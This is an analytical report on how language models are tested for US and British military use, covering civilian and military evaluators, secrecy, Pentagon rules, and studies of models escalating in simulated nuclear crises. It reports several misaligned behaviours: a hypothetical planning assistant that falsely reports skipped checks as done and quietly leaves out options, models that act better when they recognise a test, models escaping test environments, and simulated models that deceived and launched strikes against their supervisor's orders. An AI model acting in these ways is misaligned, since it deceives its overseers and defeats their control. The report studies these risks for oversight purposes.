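No organisation in the United States or Britain runs all the tests that a language model in military use would need. Civilian institutes test models and military testers test particular uses, so each would miss faults that the other could find. Few rules require either to read the other's results.

### Two kinds of test

The main civilian testers are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute, both called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. To measure a dangerous ability, evaluators set a model tasks that require it, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and count how many it completes. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, developers frequently give CAISI versions of their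 models with the safeguards reduced or removed. With the safeguards in place, a low score might only mean that the model refused to try the tasks.

Testing for unwanted behaviour takes more setup. Evaluators might give a model a program and a file that records its running times, both of which the model can edit, then ask it to speed up the program and see whether it improves the program or changes the file.

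Outside companies write some of the tests. In October 2026, for example, the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) to help government agencies judge a model's risks in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem as the first product of Scale's partnership with the centre, which apparently had a new name by then.

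Military test and evaluation starts from a requirement, for example that a camera system must detect nine in ten vehicles at three kilometres in dust. Verification checks that the system meets its safety specification, and validation checks that it does its job where troops will use it, without unacceptable risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) lists the usual steps of field testing, from war games and simulations to exercises with live forces. Testing continues after the system enters service.

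Under the Pentagon's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882, engineers list the ways a system could do harm, remove the hazards they can and reduce the rest. They rate each remaining hazard by severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and by probability. The combined rating determines how senior an official must be to accept the risk. A fault that could kill someone and is likely to occur several times in a system's life needs approval near the top of a military service.

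The standard also rates software by how much control it has. Software that only informs a person's decision gets less rigorous testing than software that acts alone, even if the possible harm is the same. Like Directive 3000.09, the standard assumes the person actually checks the advice.

### One planning assistant, tested twice

Suppose a headquarters wants an AI assistant that plans the movement of fuel and ammunition to forward units. The assistant reads databases of stocks, trucks and roads, drafts a plan and sends it to a logistics officer for approval.

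CAISI might have tested the underlying model months earlier. Its evaluators could have found that the model can break into other systems and that, on long tasks, it sometimes reports skipped checks as complete, but they would not have learned how well it plans convoys.

The military testers might require that 95 percent of plans deliver supplies on time and that no plan sends a truck over a bridge too weak to carry it. In 200 simulated movements, they find that the assistant sometimes confuses US tons with metric tons, which are about 10 percent heavier. A collapsed bridge could kill people, so they add a separate program that checks every truck's weight against every bridge's limit. But they score only the finished plans, and the assistant's log looks complete, so they do not notice the checks that the assistant skipped.

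| Fault | Civilian institute | Military test and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Confuses two kinds of ton | Misses it, having no such task | Finds it |
| Reports checks that it skipped | May find it in other tasks | Misses it if testers score only finished plans |
| Behaves better when it recognises a test | Looks for it, with mixed success | Probably misses it, since simulated movements look like tests |
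| Can break into other systems | Finds it in the original model | May find it in security testing |
| Officers approve its plans unread | Misses it, having no officers | Can find it in a realistic exercise |

A tester who knew about the skipped checks could easily add a test that compares the assistant's log with the database queries it actually made. But someone has to pass on the finding that checks were skipped, and the headquarters might be using a retrained copy that behaves differently.

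### Who sees the results

Military and civilian bodies do have some contact. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of government experts that began in November 2024 with members from the Pentagon and other departments. NIST reports that evaluators from across government may join CAISI's tests and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet released. That month it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the developers it has testing agreements with.

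Those agreements also allow testing in classified environments, so CAISI could in principle test a defence version of a model. The announcement does not mention any such test, or any requirement that military buyers consult CAISI's findings.

Intelligence agencies wanted a larger role in testing. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, disagreed over who should evaluate models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the White House had also discussed having the Pentagon lead safety testing for AI used at every level of government.

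President Trump largely sided with the intelligence agencies in Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, which told the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing the models to other trusted partners. The order forbids a mandatory licensing scheme, and the White House later told developers that the programme would leave out open-weight models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

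The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so a defence agency now has a central role in testing commercial models before release. But it is testing whether a model would be a dangerous tool for hackers, which is a question from the civilian track. A good result on its benchmark would not show that the model can plan a convoy or that it reports its own work honestly.

The NSA is also a customer. It has been trying out Anthropic's Mythos model to test the defences of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. In August its deputy director said the agency wanted "access to all the models", without distinguishing access for testing from access for use. An agency that wants a powerful hacking tool has some reason to welcome abilities that would worry a safety tester.

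The NSA has a separate AI Security Center, which Congress wrote into law in the defence act for fiscal 2025. A year later, Congress told the center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by hostile states, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026). That task concerns attacks on a model, so it would not require the center to look for faults that came from the model's own training.

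#### What secrecy prevents

The new arrangement is much more secret than the old one. Developers cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmark, and officials need only tell them the results "as appropriate" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework for the voluntary part, but it did not publish the framework or the measures that testers would use (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

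Officials also told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the order, according to a June Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican Senator Budd asked the White House in a letter to let CAISI keep publishing where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He said its public work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid them.

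It makes sense to keep some results secret, because a published list of the networks a model can break into, for example, would help attackers. But secrecy also keeps results from people who could use them. A developer cannot fix a weakness it does not hear about, and a logistics officer's test team may lack the clearance to read a finding about the model it is testing. CAISI also cannot repeat a military test without seeing the data.

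Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes a bill by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. It would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million to report past evasions of safeguards, unprompted autonomous actions and other worrying behaviour. The companies would have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate, and report new behaviour of this kind within seven days of finding it material.

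This channel would be useful in the case of the planning assistant, because the Pentagon could learn about the skipped checks even if CAISI and the NSA did not share their results. Its weakness is the word "material", because a developer might reasonably decide that an occasional skipped check is immaterial in a public chatbot, without knowing that an army uses the same model to route ammunition.

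#### Britain

In Britain a civilian body, the AI Security Institute, has kept a more central role. It belongs to the science and technology ministry. When the government renamed it in February 2025, it said the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. The NSA's British counterparts have said they have access to Mythos through the institute, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

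The Ministry of Defence also has its own policy on "dependable AI", JSP 936, from November 2024. It makes defence organisations responsible for the safety, legality and ethics of the AI they develop or buy, and requires more senior approval as the risk rises. The institute and the ministry can perhaps share findings more easily than their American equivalents, but the policy does not appear to require a project team to obtain the institute's results on the model inside its system.

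### Thirty days to deploy

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy leaves testers little time, because officials must arrange with suppliers to have the latest models ready for deployment within 30 days of public release. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes this requirement as a "primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. The requirement therefore affects which suppliers win contracts, but does not by itself order commanders to field untested models. Officials must also report every month on how fast the priority projects are deploying AI, which shows their staff that the leadership values speed.

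The Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive testing requirements that are not in statute. The strategy's list of possible "blockers" includes test and evaluation, contracting and hiring. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said the department would now treat such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Kraus also quotes the strategy as stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

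Hegseth has a case for speed, because a slow test can also lead to deaths if it keeps a better tool from troops who need it, and a model that takes two years to approve will be obsolete by the time they get it. Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers should have been removed sooner. They argue that the military habit of "test now, deploy forever" suits software that does one task and doesn't change, but that generative models do many tasks and change constantly. On that view, the Pentagon needs to test more often, which takes more people and equipment.

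In May the Pentagon raised the number of suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, but Kane and Chaudhry found no matching growth in evaluation infrastructure, staff or legal capacity. If each supplier released a new model every three months, testers would face 32 models a year, or about one every 11 days. Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 so that the officials who buy a weapon would not also evaluate it. The office faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut.

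In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress set up an alternative test pathway to "enhance agility" in new software programmes. But it also barred the Pentagon from eliminating certain cyber teams that support operational tests without first giving Congress a certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Those teams play the attacker, so they would help show whether an enemy could manipulate the planning assistant.

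The strategy also ordered the armed services to deliver catalogues of their data, at every level of classification, within 30 days (Department of War, 2026). The catalogues are meant to make the data available for AI, but they could also help testers, who need them to make the convoys or intelligence reports in their tests realistic.

#### ChatGPT's route to GenAI.mil

The 30-day rule had little visible effect on ChatGPT Mil, the version of ChatGPT on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal. OpenAI announced the project on 9 February in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). In June a company official expected it to launch in early July, but it launched on 31 August, nearly seven months after the announcement. By contrast, federal customers of OpenAI's ordinary government service got its GPT-5.6 models in August, after their public release in July.

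A former defence official who had worked on such tests told Tucker that preparing a model for the portal was "arduous". Staff have to find computing power, keep track of users' security conditions, gather the data the model will use and anticipate what people will ask it. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs military networks, builds the environment around the model. The NSA then looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

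The search for ways a model could escape its containment overlaps with the civilian worry about loss of control, and few public accounts of military testing mention similar tests. But it tests only the containment. A model that never tries to escape could still draft bad plans or hide that it skipped checks. The public accounts do not mention tests for either, although the Pentagon may have run some without announcing them.

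Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon told Tucker that they did not want to use the portal's models for combat. That lowers the stakes, though less than it may seem. An OpenAI official suggested that logisticians could use ChatGPT Mil to reconcile supply and maintenance updates and draft transport requirements, which is close to the planning assistant's work. An officer could build a rough version of that assistant by saving custom instructions on a model that has passed its security tests, without anyone having tested the new assistant on bridges.

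Later versions will probably be approved faster, since the environment now exists. It is unclear whether the NSA repeats its tests for each new version or treats the first approval as covering them all.

### Section 1533

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to write a common method for assessing AI models. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) reproduces the text, which became law in December 2025. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer leads a team drawn from the services and commands, which has the following deadlines.

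| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Name lead organisations for each field of use |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the assessment framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing all major AI systems |
| 31 December 2030 | Disband the team, after naming a successor |

The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, documentation of how a model was developed, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles. It must also set periods for validating models, and these periods could be used to require retesting after an update. The level of assessment must depend on how risky the model's final use is.

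A less obvious clause, which may matter more, requires the framework to include procedures for using assessments by agencies outside the Pentagon to meet its requirements. Military testers could use this clause to bring in CAISI's findings on a model's tendencies, restoring part of the link that disappeared when Trump rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum. But an official in a hurry might misuse it by accepting CAISI's tests in place of a test of the planning assistant, even though CAISI's tests did not cover convoys.

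The coverage also has gaps, because a "major" system must have at least 500 users in the department each year. GenAI.mil clearly meets that threshold and Maven very likely does, but a tool that helps 40 officers plan missile strikes does not, however serious its mistakes. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the most powerful systems may have only a few users when put to highly consequential uses. They also criticise the undefined terms and the slow pace, since companies will release many new models before the first assessments are due.

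Little is publicly known about the team's progress. The Pentagon had to brief Congress within 30 days of setting up the team, but it did not have to tell the public, and it has apparently not announced whether it met the June deadline. It is also unclear how the team's work fits with the standard testing methods that NSPM-11 ordered for October 2026.

Section 1533 is a statute, so the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive the duty to assess major systems. But the Pentagon writes the framework, and the board might be able to waive a test that appears only in the framework. Kraus expects the result could be less focused on safety than the law's wording suggests, given the strategy's tolerance for risk.

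Congress was more specific about intelligence agencies. Section 6603 of the same act deals with publicly available models in classified environments and calls for testing standards for common uses, covering safety and trustworthiness as well as performance. This comes closer to addressing the problem of commercial models on closed networks, but it does not cover the armed forces generally.

### The argument over what "safety" means

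Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, think civilian tests should not be a model for the armed forces at all. They argue that AI developers adopted the vocabulary of safety engineering without its rigor, which makes it easier to put untested systems into military use.

One of their examples is the *safety case*, which in engineering is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. The acceptable level of risk is set first, and the case shows that the system meets it. Google DeepMind's framework instead used a safety case to help set that level, so the standard could be adjusted to fit the system.

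Khlaaf and West also object to how the term *red-teaming* is used in AI. In computer security, a red team stages an attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. In AI, the term usually means trying to get harmful answers out of a model, without specifying a setting in which to measure the harm. Khlaaf and West compare general benchmarks to certifying a "generic" vehicle. Aviation authorities certify a particular design against particular requirements, and would not approve an airliner on the basis of its engine's performance in a car.

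Khlaaf and West's deeper objection is that AI developers now both measure risks and decide which to accept. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the wartime atomic bomb project who later helped found the analysis of nuclear risk. Starr thought experts should measure risks and society should decide which to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, but AI developers have published no comparable limit for their systems.

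Some of Khlaaf and West's criticism is clearly right. Their strongest example is from Gaza, where Israeli forces used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, although such models were known to be less accurate in Arabic. An ordinary military requirement for accuracy in the local dialect would have exposed this problem, which a general benchmark in English would miss. Khlaaf and West also criticise the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which was supposed to work out how to evaluate generative AI for defence, for taking the "capabilities evaluation" approach.

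The January strategy came out after the paper and also supports the paper's warning about vocabulary. "Imperfect alignment" sounds like an abstract flaw that a bold commander could accept, and it would have been harder to write that speed outweighs the risk of bombing the wrong building.

#### Why the old methods do not fit easily

Defenders of the civilian approach can reply that traditional assurance assesses components separately, and a general-purpose model has no components that can be assessed this way. Engineers can specify what a valve must do, measure how often it fails and combine that rate with the rates for other parts. A language model is a single large set of learned numbers that nobody wrote to a specification, and its failures depend on what people ask it.

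It is difficult to test whether a model meets a strict safety threshold. Khlaaf and West give the example of Safety Integrity Levels, which limit how often a safety function may fail when needed. The limit is 10 percent at the lowest level and 0.01 percent at the highest. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. The lowest level therefore requires about 30 tests without a failure, and the highest about 30,000. The tests must also resemble real use, and testers have to start again with each new version of the model. New models arrive every few weeks, so nobody is going to repeat this testing for every use.

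Capability tests make some of this work unnecessary. If a model cannot write working malware even with its safeguards removed, testers don't need to know how often it would try. That argument gets weaker as models become more capable, and it never applied to the planning assistant, which the headquarters wants because it is capable.

Khlaaf and West would answer that the armed forces should not use a model for a task unless someone can show it is safe enough for that task. They call work by Habli and colleagues on adapting safety cases to general-purpose AI an improvement, but object that it still has no concrete risk threshold. Their answer seems correct for targeting or route planning, because a military buyer can define the task, set an acceptable failure rate, test against it, and put a simple checking program between the model and the bridge.

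Their position is weaker on misalignment, where they treat the possibility that a model might strategically undermine its developer's controls as speculative and too vague to test. It is vague in that no company's framework gives a rate at which such behaviour becomes unacceptable, but Anthropic's later reports of Claude models getting out of test environments make it harder to dismiss. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass 30,000 convoy simulations and still behave differently in real use, because the statistics are valid only if its behaviour is the same in both. To find that kind of fault, testers need to run the staged situations that civilian evaluators use on the version of the model the headquarters has, with data realistic enough to pass for real.

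## War games played by language models

Researchers have publicly run simulated crises in which language models play a national leader or adviser. The models often escalate, moving the dispute towards force or greater force. It is less clear how much of this comes from the models and how much from the games.

### The early games

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight simulated nations interact for 14 days. In each game, one model played all eight nations. The team tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, which lacks the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. Nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The team ran each model ten times from each of three starting scenarios (peace, an invasion and a cyberattack),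 for a total of 150 games.

Each action had a score that the models never saw: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack. The researchers added up each nation's score for the day and averaged across nations, so it took 30 de-escalatory acts to cancel one nuclear strike.

All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. In the games with a peaceful opening, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 percent of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in those games, and 7 percent for GPT-4-Base. The reason given in GPT-4-Base's output for one strike was "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched a nuclear attack. These models are long out of date, but later studies build on the design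 of the games.

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) added the human comparison that the earlier games lacked. For *Human vs. Machine*, they recruited 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams through a two-move crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, 80 times in each configuration, choosing from the same 21 actions.

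GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o more often let an AI weapon handle targeting. Among teams that began with de-escalatory actions, 65 percent of human teams and 73 to 86 percent of simulated teams turned aggressive on the second move, although the margins of error are wide.

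The models were poor at imitating different kinds of people. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to their choices. A headquarters that used such a game to predict a rival's reaction would get much the same answer for a cautious rival as for a reckless one. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a George Mason University report on a war game about defending the Arctic, describes a similar weakness in an AI adversary, whose "highly rationalized" behaviour could understate the psychology of real leaders.

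### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Sometimes the program replaced a nuclear-level choice with a harsher one to simulate an accident.

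At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same percentage for nuclear threats, a much milder finding. Both figures are in the paper. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

Nine games had no deadline and could run for up to 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, at which point whichever model was ahead won. The win counts in the table exclude each model's game against itself.

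| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached the level of threatening cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | Never | Once, by choice | Twice, by simulated accident |

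GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Claude typically escalated to threatening cities whether or not there was a deadline.

The finding has spread in a more general form. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reviews how software that advises commanders could fail. They ran no games themselves, but they cite research on simulated nuclear crises as showing that frontier models have a "pronounced escalation bias" when time is short. Vincent then cited the memo for much the same claim in an article on the Banks–Gillibrand bill. If that research is Payne's, the claim rests on 12 games with a deadline and mostly on one model.

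### Single questions instead of games

The largest recent study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), used separate questions rather than games. It was a project of the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and put each version to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

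The share of answers in which a model chose a nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 to 23 percent for GLM-4.7, also a Chinese model. Nearly all of these choices were threats. No model recommended nuclear use in 2 percent or more of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so two staff officers asking the same question could get different advice about threatening nuclear use. Models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some states do threaten nuclear use earlier than others.

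The study tested the effect of pressure by adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and a strategic nuclear strike was possible. This raised the rate of nuclear options by 4 to 8 percentage points for three models, including GPT-5.2, and had no significant effect on the other five. The study did not test pressure from deadlines.

A small test of newer models also found that their decisions can depend on the enemy's nationality. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, asked models whether to destroy a missile battery, which would kill 1,000 enemy civilians but save 1,000 on their own side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none when they were American. The pattern was weaker in Claude Haiku 5.5 and absent in Claude Opus 5.5. This was an informal experiment on a personal website, but it suggests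 that a result for one model may not hold for others from the same company.

### How much the game decides

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, roughly in proportion to the difference in escalation, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. Civilian deaths did not count towards victory. The models received the results of earlier turns but not numerical values for their options, so they could still learn that more escalatory actions gained territory.

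Some of the briefings also encouraged escalation. One told the models that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required decisive nuclear action. In that scenario, Gemini made the tournament's only deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war. The choice may partly reflect the briefing.

Payne replies that a recognisable Cold War setting lets models draw on relevant knowledge, that each model played both sides, and that the three models behaved very differently under identical briefings. That difference shows that the choice of model matters. But it does not show that the high overall level of nuclear use came from the models, because all three played under rules that rewarded it.

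The effect of deadlines is also uncertain, as Payne acknowledges, because the games with deadlines used different scenarios from the games without them. Two of the deadline scenarios threatened the state or its government with destruction, which could explain escalation without any time pressure. But GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in a 15-turn contest over mineral deposits, so existential stakes cannot be the whole explanation. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would be a much cleaner test.

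GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Even at 2 percent a turn, a player would use a nuclear weapon in only about a fifth of 11-turn games, yet GPT-5.2 did so in every game with a deadline. The scenarios differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the rules, the deadline and the opponent explain much of the result. Every one of Payne's games had a winner, whereas RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, describes AI simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining.

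A game's referee can also add to the escalation if a language model decides what the players' actions lead to. Matlin (2026) calls this "escalation-through-adjudication" in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*. Rivera and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to describe the consequences in every game, although it was among the most escalatory players. They did not expect this to affect the results much. Payne avoided the problem by calculating outcomes with fixed rules.

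#### Changing the prompt

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested whether users can control escalation. They repeated the peaceful opening of Rivera's game with Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training, running each variation ten times. Lowering the model's randomness setting almost to zero cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. Telling the model to think privately about ways to de-escalate cut it by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear attacks. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

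The result is good evidence that escalation is not a fixed property of a model. It is weaker evidence that the problem is solved, because some escalation remained in every variation and the study did not measure whether the nations still achieved their aims. A nation that always gave in would therefore have scored very well. A careless instruction can presumably increase escalation, if a short one can halve it.

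Instructions meant to restrain a model can also fail. In the Taiwan game, Lamparth and colleagues tried the briefing with and without the president's three priorities, which were, in order, to protect American personnel, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the priorities were included. It may have given most weight to the first two, as the order implied, but an officer who added the third to restrain the model would not have expected this result.

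### Defence versions and real stakes

None of these experiments used a defence version of a model. Jensen and colleagues accept that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently, and say it needs separate testing. The closest evidence comes from Rivera's games, where GPT-4 never launched a nuclear attack but GPT-4-Base did so in about 7 percent of its actions. Later training can evidently make a large difference. A defence version keeps most of that training, so it should not behave like GPT-4-Base, but adapting it for military use could make it more or less likely to escalate.

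A game also has no real victims, and a model that recognises this may escalate more freely than it would in a real crisis. Rivera and colleagues told their models that actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation, though a model might still have suspected one because the nations were named after colours. Lamparth and colleagues instead stressed to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the players were only role-playing, and the results barely changed. Newer models are better at recognising tests, so that finding may not hold for them. A model could also show more restraint in a game than in a real crisis if it suspects that someone is evaluating it.

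The experts in the Taiwan game faced no real consequences either, so comparing the models with them is fair. But real leaders have more to fear than players do. Payne suggests that fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that models may lack this fear.

### What kind of failure escalation is

Suppose a staff officer asks a model how to keep a strait open, and it recommends sinking a rival's patrol boats. This could happen for at least three reasons:

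- **A badly stated goal.** The officer wrote that the strait must stay open at any cost, and the model complied.
- **A poor grasp of the situation.** The model wrongly predicted that the rival would back down.
- **A learned tendency.** The officer said that losing access was better than risking war, the model correctly predicted retaliation, and it recommended the attack anyway.

The learned tendency is misalignment, because neither the officer's order nor a factual mistake explains it. The wrong prediction is a simple error. The badly stated goal is mainly the officer's failure, although a good adviser would have questioned the order. But if a *developer* had rewarded the wrong goal in training, the result would be misalignment, because the model would pursue that goal with every user.

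Most of the evidence does not separate these causes. Gemini's all-out attack looks largely like obedience to its briefing. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 made errors of judgement, repeatedly expecting opponents to hold back, and lost every game against the other models. Its restraint was also a failure, at least for the state it led, so a low escalation score does not show that a model is doing what its user wants. The answers that changed from run to run look more like unreliability than a settled aim.

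A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 models, including Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1, provides stronger evidence of misalignment. As Fujimoto and Benz (2026) summarise it in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, models in simulated settings deceived without instruction and even launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. A bad briefing cannot easily explain a strike that the supervisor had forbidden. Better reasoning did not eliminate these behaviours.

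Nobody has established where a learned tendency to escalate would come from. Rivera and colleagues suggest that scholars write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down, and that models absorb this imbalance, but they have not tested the idea. Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both 2024 studies, told Politico that it is "almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation" and that the reason is unknown, The Decoder reported. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list escalation under misalignment and attribute it to models that pursue tactical gains without enough regard for political consequences, though that behavior could equally come from a poor grasp of politics.

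An experiment could separate the causes fairly well. Researchers could state the user's priorities in full, including which losses are acceptable, and record the model's prediction of the enemy's response before it recommends anything. If the model predicted the response accurately but still consistently escalated against those priorities across repeated runs, the likely cause would be a learned tendency. Payne already recorded predictions, so the main change would be to the goals and the rules.

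### Whether evaluators test for it

It is unclear whether any government evaluator tests models for escalation. The tests that CAISI and the NSA have announced concern other dangers, and some of the results are secret. The Pentagon tried five language models in a simulated conflict in 2023, but the aim was to see how well the models could plan, according to press reports that Rivera and colleagues cite.

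The benchmark from CSIS and Scale AI is the closest public equivalent. Its scenarios and answers are public, and Scale already works with CAISI, so there is a route into government testing. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to go further and test whether decision-support systems follow their operators' intent in "time-pressured and escalation-prone contexts".

Such tests could more easily show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. Fujimoto and Benz compare the problem with arms control, where inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one by measuring the neutrons from its warheads. No comparable measurement shows in advance whether a model will cause harm. Matlin likewise argues that war games are useful for stress-testing models that influence decisions, but that passing one does not make a model safe to use in a crisis.

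## Whether any rule covers a misaligned model in military use

No rule now in force clearly requires anyone to test a military planning tool for misalignment, watch for it in use, report it and stop the tool if it appears. Several rules require some of these steps, but they were written mostly with other failures in mind, such as inaccurate software, hostile hackers and careless users. Those failures can look the same as misalignment to the officer relying on the tool.

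### One missing option, four possible causes

Suppose a militia has blocked the road that supplies a forward base. A colonel asks an AI planning assistant for every workable way to keep the base supplied. The assistant offers three: clear the road by force, fly supplies in by helicopter, or send escorted convoys along a more dangerous route. All three are lawful and feasible. But the assistant has left out a fourth option that the colonel would have preferred, living off the base's stocks for ten days while local leaders negotiate.

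| Failure | Why the option is missing | What would reveal the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The stock database is out of date and shows four days of food, so waiting looks impossible | Comparing the database with the actual stores |
| Enemy tampering | The militia's foreign backer has altered the data that the assistant reads | Security checks on the data |
| Misuse by an operator | A staff officer who wants an attack has told the assistant to leave out negotiation | The record of instructions |
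| Misalignment | The data and instructions are sound, and the assistant rates waiting as workable if someone asks, but it has learned to leave such options out | Comparing many of its plans with plans that staff drew up independently |

Armed forces have long experience with the first three causes. They audit records, hunt for spies and discipline officers who mislead a commander. Once they have corrected the data or removed the officer's instruction, the missing option comes back. If the model is misaligned, these measures don't help, and someone has to retrain it, replace it or add a check that does not depend on it.

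The categories overlap a little. An enemy who corrupted the model's training data a year ago could leave it with a lasting tendency that only tests for misalignment would find. The developer could also have accidentally caused the omission by rewarding plans that sounded decisive. That would count as misalignment, because neither the developer nor the colonel wanted the model to leave out the option of waiting.

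One omission proves little, since human planners forget things too. Suppose reviewers examine 50 requests and find that waiting was workable in 20 of them, but the assistant listed it in only three. It listed other workable options 90 percent of the time, and at that rate it would have listed waiting about 18 times. Chance cannot plausibly explain the difference, but an officer who saw only one of the 50 plans would have had no reason to suspect anything. The assistant would have been nudging its users towards force throughout, without ever recommending an attack that looked unreasonable.

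### The evidence so far

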